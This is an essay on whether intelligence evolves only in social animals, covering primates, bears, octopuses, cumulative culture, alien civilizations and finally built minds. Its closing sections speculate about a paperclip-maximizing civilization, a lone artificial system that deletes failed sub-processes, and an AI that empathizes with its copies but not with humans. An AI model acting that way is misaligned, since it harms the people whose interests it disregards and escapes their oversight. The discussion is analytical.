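Chimpanzees, dolphins, elephants and crows are among the most intelligent animals, and they all live with others they know as individuals. If intelligence could evolve only in social species, every intelligent being produced by natural selection would have a long line of social ancestors, and selection would have had plenty of time to make it want company for its own sake. An intelligent animal whose ancestors lived alone would be evidence against the idea that intelligence evolves only in social species.

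The *social intelligence hypothesis* holds that some animals became clever mainly because they had to deal with one another. A monkey in a troop does better if it can keep track of who outranks whom, who is whose sister and who failed to return a favour. Its companions are doing the same, so the problem gets harder as they get cleverer, whereas finding fruit does not.

The best-known evidence comes from the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar, who in the 1990s compared primate species by group size and *neocortex ratio*, the volume of the neocortex (the brain's outer layer) divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, Alex DeCasien, an anthropologist who later challenged the hypothesis, describes Dunbar's graphs as showing that species that lived in larger groups had higher ratios, but species that ate more fruit did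 not. Extending this trend to the human brain gives a group of about 150 people, known as Dunbar's number. *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed* reports that several later studies also found the correlation with group size, while others did not. Most of these studies used the same brain measurements, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

*Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* defends Dunbar's hypothesis, which it describes in two steps. Primates solve a practical problem, such as how to survive, by living in close-knit groups, and they need large brains to hold those groups together. Company therefore begins as a means, as food and safety do, although the hypothesis is often taken to mean that large brains evolved for the sake of social life. The hypothesis leaves open whether animals come to want company for itself.

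### Fruit, leaves and relatives

DeCasien and colleagues (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, compared more than 140 primate species. That was over three times as many as in earlier studies, according to the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017). They measured sociality in several ways, including group size and mating system. After allowing for body size and how closely the species were related, they found that diet predicted brain size but sociality didn't. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, as did species that also ate animal protein, though to a lesser extent.

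Getting fruit may take more thought than getting leaves, because fruit is scattered, ripens at different times and often has a tough skin. But fruit is also a richer food, which could help an animal feed a large brain whatever it used the brain for. In that case, diet would explain which species could feed large brains but not why large brains were useful.

Accounting for how closely species are related can greatly change the results. An earlier study of carnivores seemed to show that social species had larger brains for their size. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* reports that when Finarelli and Flynn removed the dog family from the data, the pattern disappeared. Wolves, jackals and wild dogs may all have inherited both large brains and a tendency to live in groups from a common ancestor. If so, they are closer to one piece of evidence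 than to many independent ones.

Defenders of the social hypothesis reply that DeCasien's team measured the wrong thing. In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, Shultz and Dunbar (2022) reviewed 44 published analyses and found that sociality was associated with the absolute size of the brain and neocortex, while diet was associated with brain size relative to body size. Other researchers find a role for both, including Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*. *Why big brains?*, which compares primates with carnivores, found that diet predicted brain size more consistently than sociality in primates, though sociality had some effect. In carnivores, it found that only ecological factors mattered.

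The social hypothesis has more support across a wider range of animals. Speechley, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis*, combined 584 results from 103 studies and found a positive link between sociality and intelligence. The link held whether the studies measured brains or test performance, and whether they compared species, individuals or stages of development. But most of the research was on mammals and birds.

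Even among mammals, living in groups doesn't always go with having a larger brain. African mole-rats are burrowing rodents that get food in similar ways, but some species are strictly solitary while others live in large cooperative colonies. *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains in eusocial African mole-rats* reports that the solitary species tended to have larger brains and more neurons in the forebrain. It suggests that group life favours large brains only when members compete by outmanoeuvring one another. Cooperation needs little thought when everyone has much the same interests, so it isn't surprising that a colony of close relatives can manage with small brains.

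Social life probably contributed to intelligence in primates, though researchers still dispute how much. Bshary and Triki (2025), in *A fishy perspective on the social brain hypothesis*, suggest that the hypothesis may hold within a group of related animals without explaining differences between distantly related ones, such as fish and mammals. None of this shows that animals need company to become intelligent. To test whether they do, researchers need to study solitary animals that can solve problems.

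### Bears and the puzzle box

Zoologists ran such a test on carnivores, most of which are solitary. They gave 140 zoo animals from 39 species a steel mesh box, scaled to the animal's size, with food inside. Forty-nine animals opened the box, and they got faster with practice, so they were probably learning how it worked and not just battering it.

Species with large brains for their body size opened the box more often, but species that lived in larger groups did not. Bears, which are mostly solitary, had the highest success rate of any family, with nine of 13 opening it. Six of 25 members of the dog family succeeded. None of the five mongooses did, although banded mongooses, which live in groups of about 24, were among the most social species tested.

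The test had limits, since the zoologists tested at most nine animals of any species, and a bear that can open a box may be bad at judging another bear's intentions. Comparing so many species can also hide differences between close relatives. *Big Cat Coalitions*, a study of brain regions in the cat family, describes a similar experiment in which lions, the most social cats, did better than leopards and tigers. The researchers who ran that experiment attributed the result to the lions' social life.

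The evidence for intelligence in bears goes beyond puzzle-box tests. *In what sense are dogs special?*, a review of canine intelligence, cites reports of tool use by two species of bear and by American badgers, which are also solitary. *Multiple Determinants* notes that bears and the badger family have relatively large brains despite living largely alone. One possible explanation is that they have to know a large area. *The impact of environmental factors on the evolution of brain size in carnivorans* found that carnivores with larger home ranges tended to have larger brains for their size.

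### What octopuses can do

Bears are mammals and share a great deal with their social relatives. Octopuses are much more distantly related to social mammals. They are *cephalopods*, like squid and cuttlefish, and their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago.

An octopus has up to 500 million neurons, as many as 60% of them outside the brain, mostly in its arms. Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues (2019), in *Grow Smart and Die Young*, review what octopuses can do. They take the lids off jars and open opaque boxes to reach prey. They can pull an L-shaped container out of a crevice whichever way it lies, even when they can't see it. To eat a clam, an octopus may pull the shell open or drill through it and inject a paralysing toxin, depending on the size and species. Hunting octopuses avoid places they emptied on previous days, which suggests they remember where they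 have been.

Some of them also use tools. Several species block the entrance of their den with stones, and veined octopuses carry pairs of coconut shells across the seabed and assemble them into a shelter when needed. Carrying the shells is awkward and brings no immediate benefit, so the octopus may be planning ahead. But Amodio and colleagues point out that it might only have learned to associate coconut shells with escaping an attack. They warn that simple mechanisms can produce flexible behaviour, and that researchers have rarely examined the thinking behind what cephalopods do.

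Octopuses have almost nothing of the life that supposedly makes animals clever. They usually die within two years, most breed only once, and they don't raise their young. Cannibalism is common among cephalopods, and a male octopus may be risking his life when he approaches a female. Amodio and colleagues compare cephalopods with three groups of intelligent vertebrates:

| | Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | Crows and their relatives | Whales and dolphins | Apes |
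|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifespan | 6 months to 2 years | Over 15 years | Over 40 years | Over 40 years |
| Raise their young | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lasting bonds | None | With a mate | With several others | With several others |
| Extract hidden food, as from shells | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Danger from predators | High | Limited | Limited | Limited |

The vertebrates differ in their food and surroundings, but they all live long, raise their young and form bonds, while cephalopods do none of these.

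### Why an animal would be clever and short-lived

A large brain takes energy to grow and run, and an animal that dies young has little time to benefit from what it learns. Amodio and colleagues argue that cephalopods came to have both large brains and short lives because they lost their external shells. About 530 million years ago, a group of snail-like molluscs began to use their shells as floats, and around the same time they developed arms and a centralized brain. About 275 million years ago, the shell became internal in the ancestors of squid and cuttlefish, and the ancestors of octopuses lost it.

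Without a shell, cephalopods could move into crevices and many other habitats, where they had to find and extract varied food. But they were also soft, nourishing prey. An animal likely to be eaten soon does best to put all its energy into reproducing early, so selection favoured short lives. Predators and hard-to-get food also favoured camouflage, quick decisions and a good memory.

Living relatives that face less danger give this account some support. The nautilus kept its shell, lives up to 20 years and breeds several times. In the deep sea, where predators are scarce, one octopus species guards its eggs for more than four years. Sea slugs and their relatives are harder for the theory to explain, because several groups also lost their shells and became short-lived, but none developed a large brain. Amodio and colleagues suggest that cephalopods already had a fairly complex brain when they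 lost their shells, while slugs did not. That is plausible, but it was proposed after the fact to explain something that happened only once.

Social pressures may also have favoured intelligence in cephalopods, through the dangers of courtship. A male mourning cuttlefish can show courtship colours to a female on one side of his body while showing female colours to a rival on the other. He does this only when a single rival is watching, perhaps because several would notice the deception. If courtship did make cephalopods cleverer, it did so by rewarding deception, and gave them no reason to become fond of one another.

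In *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) compared species to test whether social life mattered for brain size. Their prediction came from a mathematical model built to explain large human brains. In the model, a larger brain uses more energy but holds more useful knowledge, which an animal can get from others or by trial and error. The model unexpectedly showed that animals relying on trial and error could also evolve large brains if their surroundings offered enough food to those who learned how to get it. The researchers call this the *asocial brain hypothesis*.

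They registered their predictions in advance and collected data on all 79 species for which they could find comparable measurements of adult brains, about a tenth of living cephalopod species. Species living on or near the seafloor had larger brains for their size than those in open water, where there is generally less food and variety. The link with habitat was about two-thirds as strong as the link between brain size and body size. Species found in shallower water also tended to have larger brains.

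Gregarious cephalopods had, if anything, slightly smaller brains than solitary ones. The standardized estimate of the link between gregariousness and brain size was −0.26, with a 95% interval from −0.60 to 0.17, so the true link could be zero or slightly positive. The estimate was similar among squid and cuttlefish alone, so the large brains of solitary octopuses didn't produce the result.

The study shows that large cephalopod brains didn't depend on living in groups. It can't show that a rich habitat caused larger brains, because clever species might have been better at living on the seafloor. It also can't show much about the effect of friendship, because "gregarious" here means swimming in schools. Amodio and colleagues describe squid schools as large but anonymous, and an animal can't return favours to neighbours it doesn't know.

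### Foraging alone and having no bonds

Octopuses aren't always alone. In Jervis Bay, Australia, divers found octopuses living close together in dens on beds of discarded shells, where they often chased, wrestled and signalled to one another. Good dens are scarce on the surrounding seabed, so the animals may gather for shelter and tolerate one another. Mated pairs of larger Pacific striped octopuses sometimes share a den and food. Basava and colleagues found a hint that the 11 species they classed as tolerant of others had larger brains than strictly solitary ones, but the sample was small and the species had little else in common.

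Some octopuses also hunt with fish. On the Great Barrier Reef, groupers show octopuses where prey is hiding, using the same signal they give moray eels, their usual partners. Amodio and colleagues treated the idea of cooperation as speculative because nobody had yet seen an octopus catch anything on such a hunt. Biologists have since filmed octopuses hunting with several kinds of reef fish. The fish scouted for places to search, while the octopus largely decided when the group moved and punched some of the fish. Such hunts can benefit all the animals without any attachment between them, and the punches suggest that octopuses can manage partners as well as tolerate them.

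In another experiment, neuroscientists gave a few octopuses MDMA (ecstasy), which makes many people feel close to others. The octopuses then spent more time near a caged octopus than they had without the drug. The drug might have brought out a sociability that octopuses normally show only when mating, or it might just have made them less afraid. The experiment was too small to show which. MDMA acts on a protein that octopuses and humans both have, probably because their common ancestor had it. So even if the drug did make the octopuses friendlier, their similarity to humans would be partly inherited.

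Orangutans are solitary in a much weaker sense. Adults spend most of their time alone, probably because fruit in their forests is too scattered to feed a group. But a young orangutan suckles for about eight years and learns what to eat and how to get it mostly by watching its mother. Adults know their neighbours and sometimes travel with them. The table's description of ape social life fits chimpanzees better than orangutans, but both form lasting bonds.

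Orangutans probably also inherited much of their intelligence from sociable ancestors, since gorillas, chimpanzees, humans and most monkeys live in groups. This makes orangutans poor evidence that intelligence can evolve without social life. They do show that an intelligent animal can forage alone, and perhaps that a lineage can stay intelligent after becoming less sociable.

Bears fall between orangutans and octopuses in how much they bond with others. Adults mostly avoid one another, but a mother keeps her cubs with her for a year or more, protects them and lets them learn from her. That bond lasts only a few years and rarely extends beyond the family. Any species whose young need long care has a reason to evolve a similar bond, even if the adults live alone. Of these three intelligent animals, only octopuses form almost no bonds.

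### How many times intelligence has evolved

Amodio and colleagues name six groups in which complex intelligence seems to have evolved: primates, whales and dolphins, elephants, crows, parrots and cephalopods. Five of the six are social, but this count can't show much about whether social life helps intelligence evolve unless biologists also know how many unintelligent lineages are social. If half of all lineages were social and social life made no difference to intelligence, at least five of six intelligent lineages would still be social about 11% of the time. If three-quarters of all lineages were social, this would happen about 53% of the time.

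The six cases aren't fully independent either. Crows and parrots are fairly closely related for birds. Birds and mammals do their most complex thinking with different parts of the brain, the nidopallium in crows and the cortex in apes, so their intelligence probably evolved separately. But both started from the brain of a common vertebrate ancestor and may have inherited some of the same tendencies. On the strictest count, intelligence evolved only twice in these cases, once in vertebrates and once in cephalopods, which are mostly solitary.

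The count also depends on how much intelligence an animal needs to qualify. If opening a puzzle box is enough, bears and raccoons qualify and solitary cases become common. If the standard is building telescopes, only humans qualify, which leaves one case to reason from.

There are few cases, but one clear exception is enough to refute the claim that intelligence requires sociality. Octopuses are an exception if opening jars, remembering which hunting grounds are empty and carrying shelters count as intelligence. They show that natural selection can produce good problem-solvers that don't form friendships, don't raise their young and sometimes eat each other.

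Octopuses offer better support for the idea that curiosity is convergent. They squirt jets of water at floating objects in a way that researchers classify as play, and they explore a good deal. Their common ancestor with humans was probably a simple creature with little capacity for either, so octopuses are one of the best available cases of inquisitive behaviour evolving twice. Their behaviour is weaker evidence that they value finding things out for its own sake, since they might explore only because it often leads to food. A better test would be whether octopuses give up food for information they can't use, as monkeys gave up water.

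Greater intelligence, or technology, may still require social life despite these cases. Orangutans may be cleverer than octopuses, but they had social ancestors and learn from their mothers. Octopuses have to learn almost everything for themselves, and Basava and colleagues point out that trial and error is slower than learning from others. They also expect solitary learners to have to stop exploring early and rely on what they already know. An octopus that learns to open a jar will die within a year or two, and its young will have to learn the skill again for themselves.

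## Whether a technological civilization needs social minds

A species whose discoveries die with their discoverers will never build a radio telescope. This observation is the basis of what might be called the filter argument. It accepts that evolution can produce clever animals without friends, as octopuses show, but holds that such animals can't get very far. The argument has four steps:

1. A spacecraft takes more knowledge than anyone could discover in one lifetime.
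2. Its builders' ancestors must therefore have kept what earlier generations discovered and added to it.
3. They could do this only if the young learned from their elders and if individuals tolerated one another well enough to share what they knew.
4. A species that lives like this is social.

If the argument works, it saves much of the first step in the optimist's case. Even if the galaxy were full of intelligent solitary species, only social ones would leave their planets.

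### Knowledge that builds up

Researchers call the process in the second step *cumulative culture*. *Children of time*, a paper on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, describes it as a ratchet, because people keep each improvement while they work on the next. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues attribute cumulative culture to forms of social learning that let humans copy one another accurately.

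Dean and colleagues tested capacities for cumulative culture by giving a puzzle box to groups of preschool children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. Longer sequences of moves earned better rewards, according to *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture*. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* reports that the more advanced solutions spread among the children but not among the other primates. The children taught, imitated and shared with one another far more than the other primates did. Dean's team concluded that cumulative culture came from these abilities together, but the species differ in so many ways that the experiment can't show which ability mattered most.

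Teaching may not be essential for technology to improve over generations. Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, had chains of people build baskets to carry as much rice as possible. Chains with teaching made sturdier baskets, but people who could only examine earlier baskets improved the amount carried just as much, so makers can pass on skill without any goodwill towards the learner.

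Part of the ability to build on what others know is probably older than humans. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, found that chimpanzees could learn from others a skill they had failed to invent themselves. The primatologist Christophe Boesch argues that wild chimpanzees developed their methods of cracking nuts and extracting honey over generations, though *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* notes that this history is inferred. But *Apes have culture but may not know that they do* concludes that human culture is far more cumulative than any documented in other animals.

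### Group size and outside contact

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that culture accumulates faster when more people learn from one another. In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most fall short, typically by an amount α (alpha), but their results vary by an amount that depends on β (beta), and occasionally someone surpasses the master. If N people learn from one another, their average skill changes in each generation by

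Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

A larger group is more likely to produce someone who surpasses the master. If β is 1 and α is 5 for some craft, the skill holds steady in a group of about 83 people. It improves by about 0.9 per generation in a group of 200 and declines by about 1.4 in a group of 20. A harder craft, with α at 7, needs about 620 people to hold steady.

Henrich used the model to explain why the Tasmanians apparently lost some of their technology after rising seas cut them off from Australia, between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) cites a review that found no overall decline. The Tasmanians stopped making simple bone tools, but they made more complex things, including clothes and canoes. Vaesen found that Henrich's model largely held up under more conservative assumptions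 in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), but Vaesen, Collard and colleagues rejected population size as the explanation in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016).

Experiments haven't settled whether larger groups make better tools. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes a study in which Derex and colleagues put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and had them draw arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game over 15 rounds. They reported that designs improved more often in larger groups. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and found that larger groups did worse.

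Fay and colleagues had 543 students build paper planes. In most groups, each student saw the planes made by the previous "generation" and then built one. Over eight generations, flights grew 1.21 metres longer when each student had one predecessor to copy, but didn't reliably improve with two or four. Students with more predecessors saw better planes at the start but copied them less accurately, perhaps because they had too much to remember. Students who each built eight planes alone improved by 1.38 metres, so a simple craft may not need culture.

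Evidence from real societies is also mixed. Among 40 groups of farmers and herders, larger populations had more varied and more complex tools (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*). But *Expanding the causal menu* quotes Collard's team as saying that over two-thirds of the tests so far don't support the population hypothesis. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running short of food predicts tool complexity better than population density does.

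These results may conflict because the number of people matters less than how they are connected. Ben-Oren, Strassberg and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity*, suggest that accounting for contact between groups could resolve the dispute. In a simulation of African hunter-gatherers, even sparse populations could keep useful techniques if camps adopted them from one another at least as fast as they lost them (*Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers*). Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, found that groups made more complex virtual objects than any lone individual could in the same time, and did best when they were large and only partly connected.

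The dispute about numbers therefore does not undermine the second step of the filter argument. The third step holds in a weaker form. Inventors need access to one another's work, including the work of outsiders, but they do not necessarily need affection or deliberate teaching.

### Predictions about aliens

The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum uses similar reasoning about intelligent aliens. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien* (2021), he argues that spaceship builders would have to convey a very large number of ideas to one another, and that any system flexible enough for this would be a language. Intelligence doesn't evolve because it might be useful later, so the ancestors of anyone who builds a radio telescope must have benefited from curiosity and communication. He expects such beings to have art and stories too, since humans sang and told stories to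 hold their groups together long before they wrote scientific papers.

Kershenbaum is less sure what form aliens' social life would take, because much of the cooperation on Earth depends on relatives sharing genes, and nobody knows what aliens would have instead of genes. He told the physicist Sean Carroll on the podcast *Mindscape* that human intelligence probably came almost entirely from social life, especially from deciding whom to help and whom to fight. Clones face fewer such conflicts, so he doubts that a society of clones would become intelligent in the same way. This is the weakest step in his argument, because researchers still disagree about whether social life or food did more to make primates intelligent.

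Others add tolerance to the requirements. An astrobiologist writing in Air & Space Magazine's *The Science of Aliens, Part I* expects intelligent aliens to descend from predators, because hunting rewards intelligence, but not to be too aggressive with one another. He contrasts chimpanzees and gorillas, whose males compete and intimidate, with *Ardipithecus*, a human ancestor from more than four million years ago. He thinks *Ardipithecus* females chose their own mates, which made groups calmer and more open to outsiders and new tools, though this is a lot to infer about an extinct ape's social life. *Interstellar Intersubjectivity*, David Dunér's chapter in the collection *Extraterrestrial Altruism* (2014), makes the narrower claim that any civilization we could communicate with would probably be socially complex. This leaves open the possibility that a silent civilization would not be.

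The philosopher Rachell Powell, who wrote *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), thinks social life is not enough to produce a technological civilization. In an interview on Carroll's website, Preposterous Universe, she says that brains evolved separately in arthropods, cephalopods and vertebrates, which suggests that evolution tends to produce minds. But cumulative culture on a human scale evolved only once. By her account, humans may have had language, imitation and close cooperation for hundreds of thousands of years before their culture began to accumulate quickly, and for about 99% of their history they had no more effect on their surroundings than other social carnivores. She suspects the change needed dozens of separate adaptations that happened to come together.

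Powell's point doesn't refute the filter argument, which is only that technology needs social life, not that social life leads to technology. But one technological species is poor evidence that social life is necessary. *Children of time* explains that anyone who asks how common intelligence is must belong to a lineage that met all the requirements, so evidence about how likely each requirement is to be met has to come from other lineages. Our own history can't show which of its features were requirements. Our ancestors came to walk on two legs, for instance, but Kershenbaum doesn't think aliens would need to.

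### Cooperation inside a body

Biologists also use evolutionary theory to make a prediction about aliens that depends less on human history. Complex organisms on Earth arose when simpler ones joined together. Genes combined into genomes, simple cells merged into more complex ones, cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies that act almost like single animals. Biologists call these changes *major transitions*. Afterwards the parts can reproduce only through the whole, and there is little conflict between them.

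Selection usually favours parts that copy themselves at the expense of others, so a major transition needs something that aligns the parts' interests almost perfectly. All the cells in a human body descend from one fertilized egg, so a liver cell loses nothing genetically by helping an egg or sperm cell reproduce. In termites, the alignment depends on the queen having one mate. A worker then shares half her genes, on average, with a sibling, the same as with her own offspring, so raising either passes on as many of her genes. If the queen had m mates who fathered equal numbers of young, a worker would share an average of 1/4 + 1/(4m) of her genes with a sibling. With two mates, that is 3/8, and she would do better to have her own young unless she could help raise enough extra siblings to make up the difference. The interests of unrelated partners can also align if neither can reproduce without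 the other, as with aphids and the bacteria that make nutrients for them.

This reasoning suggests that complex aliens would also consist of smaller units that once lived independently, with something at each level that suppressed conflict. Cooperation of this kind may be close to universal among complex living things, but we can infer little about their values from it. Octopuses sometimes eat one another, even though their bodies arose through the same transitions as those of bees.

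### Social in ways we would find repellent

Alien societies might be more like insect colonies than human societies. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience if it became as intelligent as a human, but not necessarily the same one as ours. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it their sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

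Darwin's imagined people could pass the filter. They might teach their young, share their food and build telescopes, and still regard these killings as a matter of conscience. The filter argument might show that technological beings follow some shared rules, but it can't show which rules.

Powell thinks social insects have something like laws. A dominant chimpanzee can bully others into obeying, but in insect colonies subordinates enforce rules, mostly about reproduction, on everyone. She regards this as the same kind of social structure as human norms, though produced by very different minds. But she thinks insects can teach us nothing about how to organize our own society, apart from some practical ideas such as quarantine.

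Motives can differ as much as rules. Powell points out that some insects bury their dead, probably to prevent disease. Humans may have started for the same reason, although they explain burial in terms of respect or an afterlife.

Hives may never become technological. An astrobiologist argues in Air & Space Magazine that colony insects follow genetic programs and can't easily adapt to change. But Powell cites evidence that bees learn abstract ideas, such as "same" and "different", and transfer them from sight to smell. So the rigidity of insect colonies is weak evidence that a more intelligent hive is impossible.

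### Whether only peaceable civilizations last

A second filter might act after a species invents powerful weapons. According to an argument associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan, violent civilizations tend to destroy themselves, so those that last a long time will mostly be peaceful.

Even a rare trait can become nearly universal among old civilizations if it greatly reduces the risk of self-destruction. Suppose, as an invented example, that 99 out of 100 new technological civilizations are violent and have a 10% chance of destroying themselves each century, while the remaining one is peaceable and has a 0.1% chance. After 1,000 years, about 97% of the survivors would still be violent, but after 10,000 years only about one in 350 would be.

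But the filter selects for anything that prevents self-destruction, not only kindness. A dictator who controlled every weapon might prevent war, and a population of identical minds might have nothing to fight about. A reader's comment on the economist Robin Hanson's *A Zoologist's Guide to Our Past* (Overcoming Bias) suggests that the technology to harvest a star's energy could also power a devastating weapon, so a civilization might spread to other stars only after ensuring that everyone shared the same aims. That would select for uniform aims, which need not include friendship.

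Surviving its own weapons is also weak evidence of how a civilization treats others. *Alien Axiology* discusses the idea behind Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, that civilizations want above all to survive and keep growing, so they fight over limited resources. The post replies that a species foolish enough to start a galactic war would lose to more intelligent opponents. But starting a war can be rational for the stronger side, as it often has been for conquerors on Earth. Peace at home may even make a species more dangerous abroad. Powell describes an evolutionary account in which altruism within human groups developed because it helped them compete with other groups.

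Kershenbaum's more practical reason for hope is that a civilization able to travel between stars would have enough energy to make whatever it wanted, so he sees no reason for it to harm us. Human colonists, by contrast, went abroad for gold and slaves because they didn't have enough of either at home. His argument assumes that the civilization's wants are limited, but a paperclip maximizer would always want more. Hanson compares such a civilization to life on Earth, which has already used up most of the chemicals it can turn into more life. Bacteria have left the mountains alone only because they can't turn rock into more bacteria, but an advanced civilization could use the rock.

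### Minds that someone builds

Hanson's main objection is that Kershenbaum predicts what aliens will be like from the history that led up to their technology. Hanson expects to meet aliens in about a billion years, and thinks designed change will largely replace natural selection on Earth within a thousand years. He can accept that aliens' ancestors needed something like sociality and language, but not that their descendants will still have families, pets and books after millions of years of redesign.

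Kershenbaum replied that he is a zoologist and had confined such beings to a single chapter. There he argues that artificial minds would still face mutation, death and competition with minds like themselves. Competition may well lead them to develop strategies for dealing with one another, but, as the models of cooperation showed, they could use those strategies without liking company.

The filter therefore applies most directly to the species that builds the first artificial minds. Machines can preserve knowledge in ways that the filter's second and third steps don't allow for. Humans take years to learn a skill because nobody can copy it from one brain to another, but a computer program can pass on an exact copy of a skill it has learned. In Henrich's formula, exact copying makes α zero, which gives progress for a group of any size, even a group of one. A machine that doesn't age or lose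 its records also needs no successors to preserve its knowledge.

A technological civilization might consist of a single system with no equals. It could divide its work among many processes without negotiating with them or having to tolerate strangers. It wouldn't need language to coordinate its parts, since they would already have the plan.

Derex and Boyd's results suggest one reason for such a system not to be completely uniform. Identical copies that share every discovery at once might all follow the same line of research, whereas partly separate groups can explore different ones. The system might therefore run thousands of different researchers and limit contact between them. But it would need their variety, not their company, and it could delete any whose line of work failed.

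## From care for partners to care for others in general

The mechanisms described so far that could turn cooperation into a final value all favour care for particular others, such as relatives, partners who can read one's motives, or neighbours who probably share one's values. How well outsiders would fare under the rule of a mind shaped this way depends on how far its concern extends beyond those it was useful to care about.

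### Kindness that needs enemies

Kindness to insiders may even depend on hostility to outsiders. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, asked how humans could have evolved both to make sacrifices for their own group and to be hostile to other groups, when either trait leaves a person with fewer offspring. They simulated 20 groups of 26 people who could inherit either trait or both.

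An *altruist* gives up c to add b to a common fund, which all n members of the group share equally. Since b is larger than c but b/n is smaller than c, every contribution helps the group and hurts the contributor. A *parochial* person is hostile to other groups and so gets none of the benefits that tolerant people get from dealing with tolerant outsiders. Only people with both traits fight, because the rest either aren't hostile to outsiders or won't risk their lives for the group.

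In each generation, every group meets another:

1. The meeting turns hostile with probability 1 − tᵢtⱼ, where tᵢ and tⱼ are the proportions of tolerant people in the two groups.
2. A hostile meeting becomes a war with a probability equal to the difference between the groups' proportions of fighters, because evenly matched groups avoid fighting.
3. The group with more fighters either wins or fights to a draw, and 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If it wins, a proportion of the losing group's survivors also die, equal to 2.5 times the difference in fighters.
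4. The winners' children take the places of the dead.

Suppose two groups meet, one with 60% fighters and the other with 40%, and everyone else is tolerant. The meeting turns hostile with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76, and a hostile meeting leads to war one time in five. The stronger group wins 60% of these wars, and the winners of each war kill half of the losing group's survivors.

According to Choi and Bowles's *Algorithm Structure*, a summary of the program, the simulation began with no altruists and no parochial people, so both traits had to arise by mutation. Over a very long run, the population usually consisted either mostly of altruists who were hostile to outsiders or mostly of people who got on with outsiders and did nothing for their own group. Switches between these two states were rare and abrupt.

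Neither altruism nor hostility to other groups could survive without the other. Altruists who weren't hostile lost out to the selfish members of their own group, and hostile people who wouldn't fight gave up the benefits of trade and won nothing in return. The two traits survived together because groups with many fighters replaced groups with few, although any single fighter would have had more offspring by dropping either trait.

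The population never settled into a state where most people were both generous to their own group and friendly to outsiders. Some people were tolerant because they benefited from trade, which is no reason to care about someone with nothing to trade. The warlike state didn't require an unusual number of war deaths. About 3.6% of the population died in war each generation, less than a third of the rate that Choi and Bowles cite for early humans.

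The simulation shows only that war could have made humans generous to one another. Bowles sums up the idea in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *With Love Comes War*, saying that we may have become good-natured "precisely because of our warlike nature". Choi and Bowles deliberately left out another way for altruism to spread, in which generous groups send out more emigrants. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reports that researchers still dispute the role of conflict, and that rival explanations include raising children together and the need to find food together. The link between kindness and hostility came from the simulation's payoffs, not from the traits themselves. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* describes the two traits as independent preferences, so a species that became generous for another reason would not have to hate its neighbours.

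### Sixty societies and one species

Humans widely agree that cooperation is good. In 2019, the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues published a study of ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies. They looked for moral judgments of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting other people's property. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were favourable.

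This is good evidence against the idea that each culture invents its morality from nothing. It is weak evidence about other species, because all 60 societies inherited the same social instincts, which makes them closer to one case than to 60. If Darwin's imagined hive people existed, a survey of 60 hives might find just as much agreement that sisters should kill their brothers.

We also can't infer much from the agreement about whether people apply these values to outsiders. A raiding party needs loyalty, courage, obedience and a fair way to divide the loot, so a society could honour most of Curry's list and still rob and kill its neighbours.

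### Where empathy comes from

Empathy seems a more promising route to general concern, because people can feel it for strangers. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, on If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that it arose from our ancestors' need to predict friends and rivals. Other people's brains were too complicated to work out from scratch, but our ancestors had similar brains and could use them as templates by imagining being the other person. What they imagined wasn't completely separate from their own feelings, so people wince when a stranger drops a rock on his toe.

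If this is right, empathy depends on the predictor resembling the one it predicts. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that because an AI has no toes and no nerves that signal pain, it must learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself. The same reasoning suggests that an AI could use the shortcut on its own copies. It might then feel something like empathy for other machines but none for us.

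The researcher Beren Millidge thinks empathy can arise without a special evolutionary history. A brain can't experience every situation, so it learns to guess how rewarding a new one will be from its similarity to familiar ones. Its representation of "I am being hugged" probably resembles its representation of "she is being hugged", so seeing her hugged should also feel somewhat good. On this account, evolution often reduced this natural empathy, for instance by excluding rivals and outsiders from it.

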